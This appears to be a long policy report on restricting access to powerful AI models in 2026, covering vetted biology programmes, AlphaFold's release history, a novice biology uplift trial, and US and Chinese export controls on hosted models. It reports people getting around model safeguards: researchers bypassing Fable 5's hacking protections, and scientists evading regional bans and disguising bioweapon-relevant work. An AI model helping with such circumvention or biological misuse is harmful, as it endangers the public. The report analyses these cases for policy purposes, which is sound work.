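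The benefits also arrive slowly. In the United States, a new drug reaches approval roughly 10 to 15 years after the discovery of its target, the molecule in the body it acts on, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). AI can shorten only some of that time. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* attributes many of the delays to policy and operations rather than to the science. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, including two to design the molecule. If a model halved the design time, patients would get the drug after 11 years.

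This weakens the argument for a head start, which was the basis for Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail by six or seven months in hacking. If the same is true in biology, the head start would end long before a new drug reached anyone. Scientists could use the time for quicker defences, such as better screening of DNA orders. But the main reason to restrict a biological model is to keep it from dangerous people for as long as possible. Giving legitimate scientists access quickly still matters, because a three-month delay at the start of a drug's development can make patients wait three months longer for it a decade later.

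Biology filters, like cybersecurity filters, have difficulty because good and bad uses can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Researchers who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### OpenAI's programmes for biologists

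OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply for access. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere with an Enterprise or Business agreement have been able to apply. A subscription alone does not give access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit GPT-Rosalind to approved staff working on secure systems. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Approved staff can use the model to analyse genomes and proteins, plan experiments and work out why one failed. In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, on unpublished RNA sequences, the model beat about 95% of 57 earlier human expert scores at predicting what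 a sequence does and about 84% at designing sequences. OpenAI counted the best of ten attempts, which makes the results look better than a typical attempt would. The launch announcement lists no subjects that GPT-Rosalind still refuses, so a laboratory cannot tell from it whether its work would be blocked.

OpenAI has a separate scheme for biological work with its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* permits vaccine and drug development, public-health work and supervised teaching, among other uses, but customers may do only what their approved application describes. US pathogen certificates have the same limit. The customer must put someone in charge of watching for insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These duties guard against a trusted employee with bad intentions better than an identity check does. However, OpenAI relies largely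 on the customer's word that it fulfills them. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it judges this necessary.

Everyone else can use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another way for selected institutions to get access, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can seriously hinder some legitimate researchers.

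### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Its classifiers passed biological questions to the less capable Opus model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but refining the classifiers first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. On 7 August it narrowed the classifiers, which cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

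Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to close that gap. It gives verified professionals access to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, but keeps the safeguards in other areas, including hacking. It is more cautious than a plan The Decoder reported in June, which was to let selected researchers use Fable 5 with no biology or chemistry safeguards.

It also took time. Anthropic announced on 27 August that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. For most of the summer, biologists who had a good reason to use its best model had no way to prove that they did. Only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it soon after the announcement, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

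Drug companies may dislike the 30-day retention of Mythos data, because their requests may describe a molecule they have not yet patented. The exemptions Anthropic describes for Mythos 5.2 cover only customers in the cyber programme.

Scientists outside the programme get a weaker model at a lower price. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit laboratories, with Opus models for those in biology and chemistry. Applicants for its rare-disease grants could also ask for exemptions from the biology classifiers. The weaker models may be almost as capable. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, above Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% and a little below Mythos 5.2. Outsiders may get worse results from Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so for this kind of work the choice of safeguards may matter more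 than the choice of model.

### Design tools that anyone can download

General models do some of their best biological work by operating specialised tools, many of which are free. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it open-source programs for designing and folding proteins and asked for proteins that would stick tightly to 12 targets. Designing these "binders" is the first step towards many drugs. Outside laboratories made the proteins and found that nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. One target was a protein of the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. A scientist developing a Nipah treatment needs help with the virology and molecular design that Anthropic blocks in its public model.

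The restriction on Mythos limits who can use its skill with these programs, but anyone can get the programs themselves. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2026 safety review that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, so at most about 11 control who may use them. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and about six in ten of those were fully open source.

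The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, proposes keeping low-risk tools open and using managed access for riskier ones. Under managed access, developers would check who a user is and whether they have a legitimate need, with stricter checks for tools that could do more harm. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) also considers safeguards built into the tools.

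Managed access is harder for these tools than for Claude or GPT-Rosalind, because many come from university groups that routinely publish their code and have no staff to review applications. A shared platform, like the one Shevlane suggested for hosting models, could review applications for them. It would need money, and scientists in poorer countries or at little-known institutions would need a way to show that they qualify. Managed access would not recall copies already in circulation, so it could help most with tools that nobody has published yet.

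Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Scientists can then use the model for most research without being vetted. But it is less useful to people studying those viruses, and anyone can download the weights and try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

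Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal model made more than 30 open tools about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. Anthropic released the improved code to everyone, although the public cannot use the model. Small laboratories could gain a great deal, since the company's earlier protein-design work had allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, more than most designers can afford. But unlike a software patch, the improved code is itself a tool, and it also runs faster for careless or malicious users. Anyone sharing results in biology therefore has to judge the danger of each result as well as the danger of the model that produced it.

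### AlphaFold's two release routes

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, shows how much good sharing results can do and the limits of that approach. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

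| Date | Release | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Code and weights of AlphaFold 2 | No commercial use of the weights until January 2022 |
| July 2021 | Public database of about 350,000 predicted structures | None on who may use it |
| July 2022 | Database expanded to more than 200 million structures | None on who may use it |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 paper and free web server, without the code | Non-commercial use, a daily quota and a fixed list of small molecules |
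| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code, with weights on request | Non-commercial use; weights for academics, at Google DeepMind's discretion |

Google DeepMind built the AlphaFold database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. Biologists can look up a protein there without an account, a powerful computer or any skill in running AI models. According to the Nobel committee, which awarded AlphaFold's creators a share of the 2024 chemistry prize, more than two million people in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind also published the model, so the database didn't replace access to it. But the database shows that most of the demand for a model's answers can sometimes be met without giving people the model.

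That worked because people mostly wanted the shapes of proteins that exist in nature, and there are few enough of those to predict in advance. Nobody could do the same for protein design, because a chain of only 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. The combinations of proteins and possible drugs that AlphaFold 3 can examine are also far too many to list. People who want a new protein or drug need to run the model or have someone run it for them.

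AlphaFold 3's web server was such a service, and it was limited mainly for commercial reasons. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, uses the technology to develop drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* in 2024 that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. The server's restrictions fit that explanation, because they kept users from testing their own candidate drugs, which is what a competitor would most want to do. Students and academics could use the server freely for other work.

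Safety played some part, and Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, before the release. But a ban on commercial use shuts out harmless start-ups without stopping a dangerous academic. Hundreds of scientists protested that they could not check the paper's claims without the code, and the company then promised to release it within six months.

The limits also had little lasting effect on who could use the capability. In November 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy that companies may use freely. If Google DeepMind had restricted AlphaFold 3 purely for safety, the restriction would have delayed wider access by about six months.

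### What 153 novices could do with AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

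The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
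| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main result is one person. Only the last row is statistically significant, though people who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the other. Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

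The trial therefore makes it unlikely that models of that time had a very large effect on novices, but it cannot rule out a substantial one. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attacker would also have to buy materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out, but could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

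The models were particularly weak at helping with DNA assembly. They often gave participants the wrong sequences and chemicals, and beginners could not spot the errors. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind's most notable improvement over GPT-5.4, on one set of biology tests, was in designing the DNA and enzymes for this kind of work. Newer models may therefore have removed one of the obstacles that stopped the novices, but nobody has repeated the trial. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that some of the remaining difficulty is in learning manual skills.

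### Newer models and trained scientists

Anthropic's assessments of newer models are more worrying. In August 2026 it said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. It then evaluated Mythos 5.1 with automated tests, expert attempts to misuse it, and a planning exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts. Anthropic found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but below the next risk tier in its safety policy, and kept the same restrictions on research biology.

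These findings are consistent with the trial. Anthropic mostly measured knowledge and planning, and Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on such measures can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. Trained biologists already have the manual skills and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model with better knowledge could help them much more. The trial provides almost no evidence about trained biologists, who are also the people most likely to apply for a verification programme.

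Some trained scientists have already tried to hide what they were using AI for. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that in September Anthropic published five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biology that could have helped develop weapons. In one case, from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists got around Anthropic's ban on users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the people or countries, partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

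Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that all five cases involved the company's less capable models, so restricting Mythos would not have prevented them. Asking for proof of a scientific job would not have prevented them either, since these users were scientists. Vetting could have helped by checking where they worked and comparing their requests with an approved project, but Anthropic would still have needed to monitor what they did afterwards.

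The case for vetting biologists thus depends more on how large the harm could be than on proof that AI has increased it. The trial gives little support for tightly restricting novices' use of mid-2025 models. No comparable trial exists for the newest models, and waiting for one before restricting them would mean accepting an unknown risk of irreversible harm. It is also reasonable to ask the companies for better evidence, because they decide which scientists may use the best tools. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place.

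## Export licences for using an AI model: the United States in June 2026 and China's draft

Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their restricted models, but for 18 days in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The department acted under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Users never receive a copy of these models, so the department was treating remote use as an export.

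### Three letters

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central requirement that Anthropic apply for a licence before transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. An individual is a foreign person if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a Canadian on a work visa in California, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

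Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, using a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

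Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A and to their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the list includes more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

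On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said the department could bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

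| Letter | Licence requirement | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | All foreign persons, both models | Shut down for everyone | Shut down for everyone |
| 26 June | Lifted for Mythos 5 at listed organisations | Back for more than 100 US institutions | Still shut down |
| 30 June | Withdrawn for both models | Still only for a set of US organisations | Back worldwide on 1 July |

None of the letters granted a licence. The department imposed a requirement, narrowed it and removed it after daily negotiations, so the episode does not show how long an application would take or why officials might refuse one. The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the requirement ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the company was still coordinating with officials on restoring the model to other Glasswing members at home and abroad.

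### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

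David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had shown that people could use the public model as a cyber weapon. He said that officials asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. Semafor also reported that officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations too closely linked to China, apparently referring to a South Korean telecommunications provider.

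Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that less capable models already on the market produced the same results in its tests. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards, so it had aimed to make each way around them narrow or hard to find, and to watch for abuse. It wrote that developers could hardly release new models if governments withdrew a model over every narrow weakness. Anthropic also objected that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern, and said that a power to block unsafe models should rest on a fair and transparent statutory process. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

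Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have done next. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so officials had reason to take even a small gap in them seriously. The government did not publish its own evaluation, so outsiders have only Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

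As part of the settlement, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding.

A rule about nationality was a poor way to close the gap, whatever its size, because an American can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreigner can. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, US citizens would have kept Fable 5 with the weakness unrepaired, while a nurse in Denmark would have lost access. Nationality is more relevant to the fear of foreign military intelligence, but the order also covered citizens of close allies, and a spy service can work through an American's account.

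Some observers suspected another motive. Earlier that year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, but there is not enough public evidence to establish the motive.

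### How export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Much of the system relies on a public list of controlled items.

In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

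Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- A section of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

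The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the section concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied to people from every country.

The order also depended on the rule for deemed exports. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An American firm that shows controlled chip designs to a French engineer in Texas is treated as exporting them to France. The rule makes sense for knowledge that people can carry home in their heads. It applies only if there has been a "release", and with an AI model, whether a release has occurred depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

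| What the government controls | Whom this affects | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can reach the file | Closest, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because users receive neither weights nor source code |

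Lutnick's order extended to the last row. BIS had taken a different view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies have relied on widely. They said that a foreign customer who uses software on an American company's servers does not receive an export, provided the company transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

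Members of Congress also seem to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS could already do what it did to Anthropic. It had not become law by June.

The department's best answer may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If using a model can transfer its abilities, use begins to look like a release. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Distillation is a better argument for restricting use as a matter of policy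 than for this reading of the law, and even as policy it supports limits on mass querying more than a ban on every foreign user.

The department could instead have argued that dangerous answers are controlled technology. Lutnick did not argue this; the letter named the models but identified no controlled items that their answers would help someone make. A later order based on this theory might restrict the benefits of a model as well as its use. An American company that used Mythos 5 to find a flaw might then need a licence to send the details to a maintainer in Germany, unless an exception applied.

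### Who lost access and who kept it

The order cut off people with no connection to the government's concern. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The UK AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so the shutdown interrupted one of the teams best placed to find further weaknesses. Defense One (2026) reported that the order also raised questions about how US cyber agencies would keep using the technology.

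Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a place in Project Glasswing after months of talks with the European Commission, and ENISA would have been the first European body to get such access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. A meeting to continue those talks went ahead in June, but the two sides now had to discuss whether any arrangement could satisfy the Commerce Department. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, describes ENISA as cut off, but since the talks were unfinished, it probably lost a promised place rather than existing access. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to build its own models.

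Some of Anthropic's early partners still had the older Mythos Preview, because Lutnick's letter restricted only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Constantin names Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, as examples. Leaving Mythos Preview unrestricted was defensible because Anthropic had vetted the organisations using it, but Anthropic had also vetted the partners who lost Mythos 5.

On 14 June technology and security executives asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) counted more than a hundred signatories, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. They argued that other models could also find flaws and write working exploits, according to iTnews' *Security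 leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

The two halves of that argument are in some tension. If other models did the same work, defenders lost little when these models went offline, but if these models were much better, attackers also had more to gain from them. The argument is strongest for Mythos 5, because its users were vetted defenders who lost its full abilities, while the weakness reported in Fable 5 had, on Anthropic's evidence, given attackers nothing new. Defenders lost less with Fable 5, which blocked most security work anyway.

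Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the order left defenders less time. For a company that had Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, the 18 lost days would be about a tenth of a six-month head start.

### Licensing people by nationality

Gloster also warned that a broad ban on foreign nationals would split security teams, slow patching and push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. Many American technology companies employ engineers who are not US citizens. Under the 12 June letter, a team that included such engineers could have used Mythos 5 only by denying them access to it.

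Checking users would have been awkward even with more notice. A passport proves citizenship, but a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a lawful permanent resident of the United States, who would not need a licence. Developers would therefore have to collect immigration records, even from people who use the model only for routine tasks such as spreadsheets. A business account may have thousands of users, and some companies build the model into products for their own customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to consider internal controls for establishing the nationality of AI users.

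The 26 June letter avoided much of this by approving organisations together with their foreign staff. In practice, access to Mythos 5 depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could use the model while an American at an unlisted one still had to wait. Approving organisations is easier to administer, and an employer can vet and supervise its staff in ways a developer cannot. The letter also put the Commerce Secretary in the position Anthropic had held in April, choosing users from a list, with the power to remove any of them.

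### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had been building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's claim that no existing export classification covers access to models hosted in the cloud. Legion also argued that the models qualify as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from control under a separate sanctions law.

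Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek to suspend enforcement in the meantime. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a hosted model is an export. A future challenge could also end without a ruling, because the government can lift an order before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

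Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had meanwhile sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter dated 18 June, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, and whether it had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide whether to restore access. They requested a reply by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published one.

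Kessler answered some of the same questions at a separate House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). The order had not gone through an interagency review, and Kessler said it did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter needs no formal approval from them. The decision to require a licence therefore received less outside scrutiny than an application for one would have. Kessler said CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. Kessler added that developers now knew BIS had tools to use if they ignored the voluntary arrangements in the president's June executive order.

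Anthropic's position remains uncertain because the 30 June letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane had represented Legion and so had a side in the dispute, but the clause it quotes leaves the decision to the department. Customers are in an even weaker position because they had no part in the negotiations, and the settlement neither compensates them for the 18 days nor entitles them to a warning next time.

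### China's draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. It would add 40 entries, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the new entries concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

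*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the draft's main AI entries. China would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for settings such as national defence and critical infrastructure. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above the size threshold. Size is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model trained for hacking could do more harm than a larger general one. The capabilities test could cover such a model, depending on how officials define the test.

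The draft differs most from the American order in what counts as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Under this rule, a Chinese company would need permission to install such a model on servers in Brazil, but a Brazilian firm could send questions to the same model in China without an export licence. This distinction is close to the one BIS drew in its advisory opinions, and to Shevlane's distinction between using a system and possessing it.

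China's draft would help to keep valuable technology at home while letting foreigners continue to benefit from it as a service, but it would do nothing to stop a foreign criminal from misusing a hosted model, which would remain the job of the company running it. The American order did restrict foreign misuse, but it also removed nearly all foreign benefit, and it did not require Americans to get a licence.

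China's commerce ministry said that, among other aims, it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The draft would probably have only a modest effect on misuse, because it exempts technology that developers have already released as open source.

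The draft was still a proposal on 29 October, when EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported on it, and the ministries do not appear to have finalised it by early December. But it already has some practical effect, because exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October.

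## The US trusted-partner framework and the vulnerability clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a milder approach to the same problem. It invites AI developers to show the government their best hacking models before release and to work with the government to choose the first outside users. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which could help organisations that never use those models.

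### From classified test to trusted partner

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

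Keeping the test secret is partly justified, because developers could train their models on published tasks, and attackers might learn from a published threshold which skills the government fears most. But secrecy also prevents developers from working out for themselves whether their next model will be covered, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

A developer that takes part goes through four steps:

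1. It asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, who get early access.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. It also gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

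A full 30-day review would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead over open-weight models, if the makers of those models kept working at the same pace. Government agencies could spend that time repairing their own systems, although the order leaves it to a later framework to set the rules for how they may use the model.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. However, another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export powers that the Commerce Department used ten days later. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company left off a partner list could not sue under it.

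### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, but they began limiting access before it existed. In late June the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

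OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). More than 100 American institutions regained Mythos 5 the same day. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's customers, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI may have chosen the customers itself and officials may have raised no objection, but even then they could probably have kept a company off the list.

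The government had some reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much output. But it did not reach the Critical level on OpenAI's risk scale. In tests on the Firefox browser and on Chromium, the code underlying Google's Chrome, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own.

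OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and partners abroad. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. The public launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive negotiated with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, and that the company said it had received a green light from the government. Without a public account of the changes made during those talks, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model any safer.

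The request also divided the president's allies. David Sacks, who had defended the export order against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

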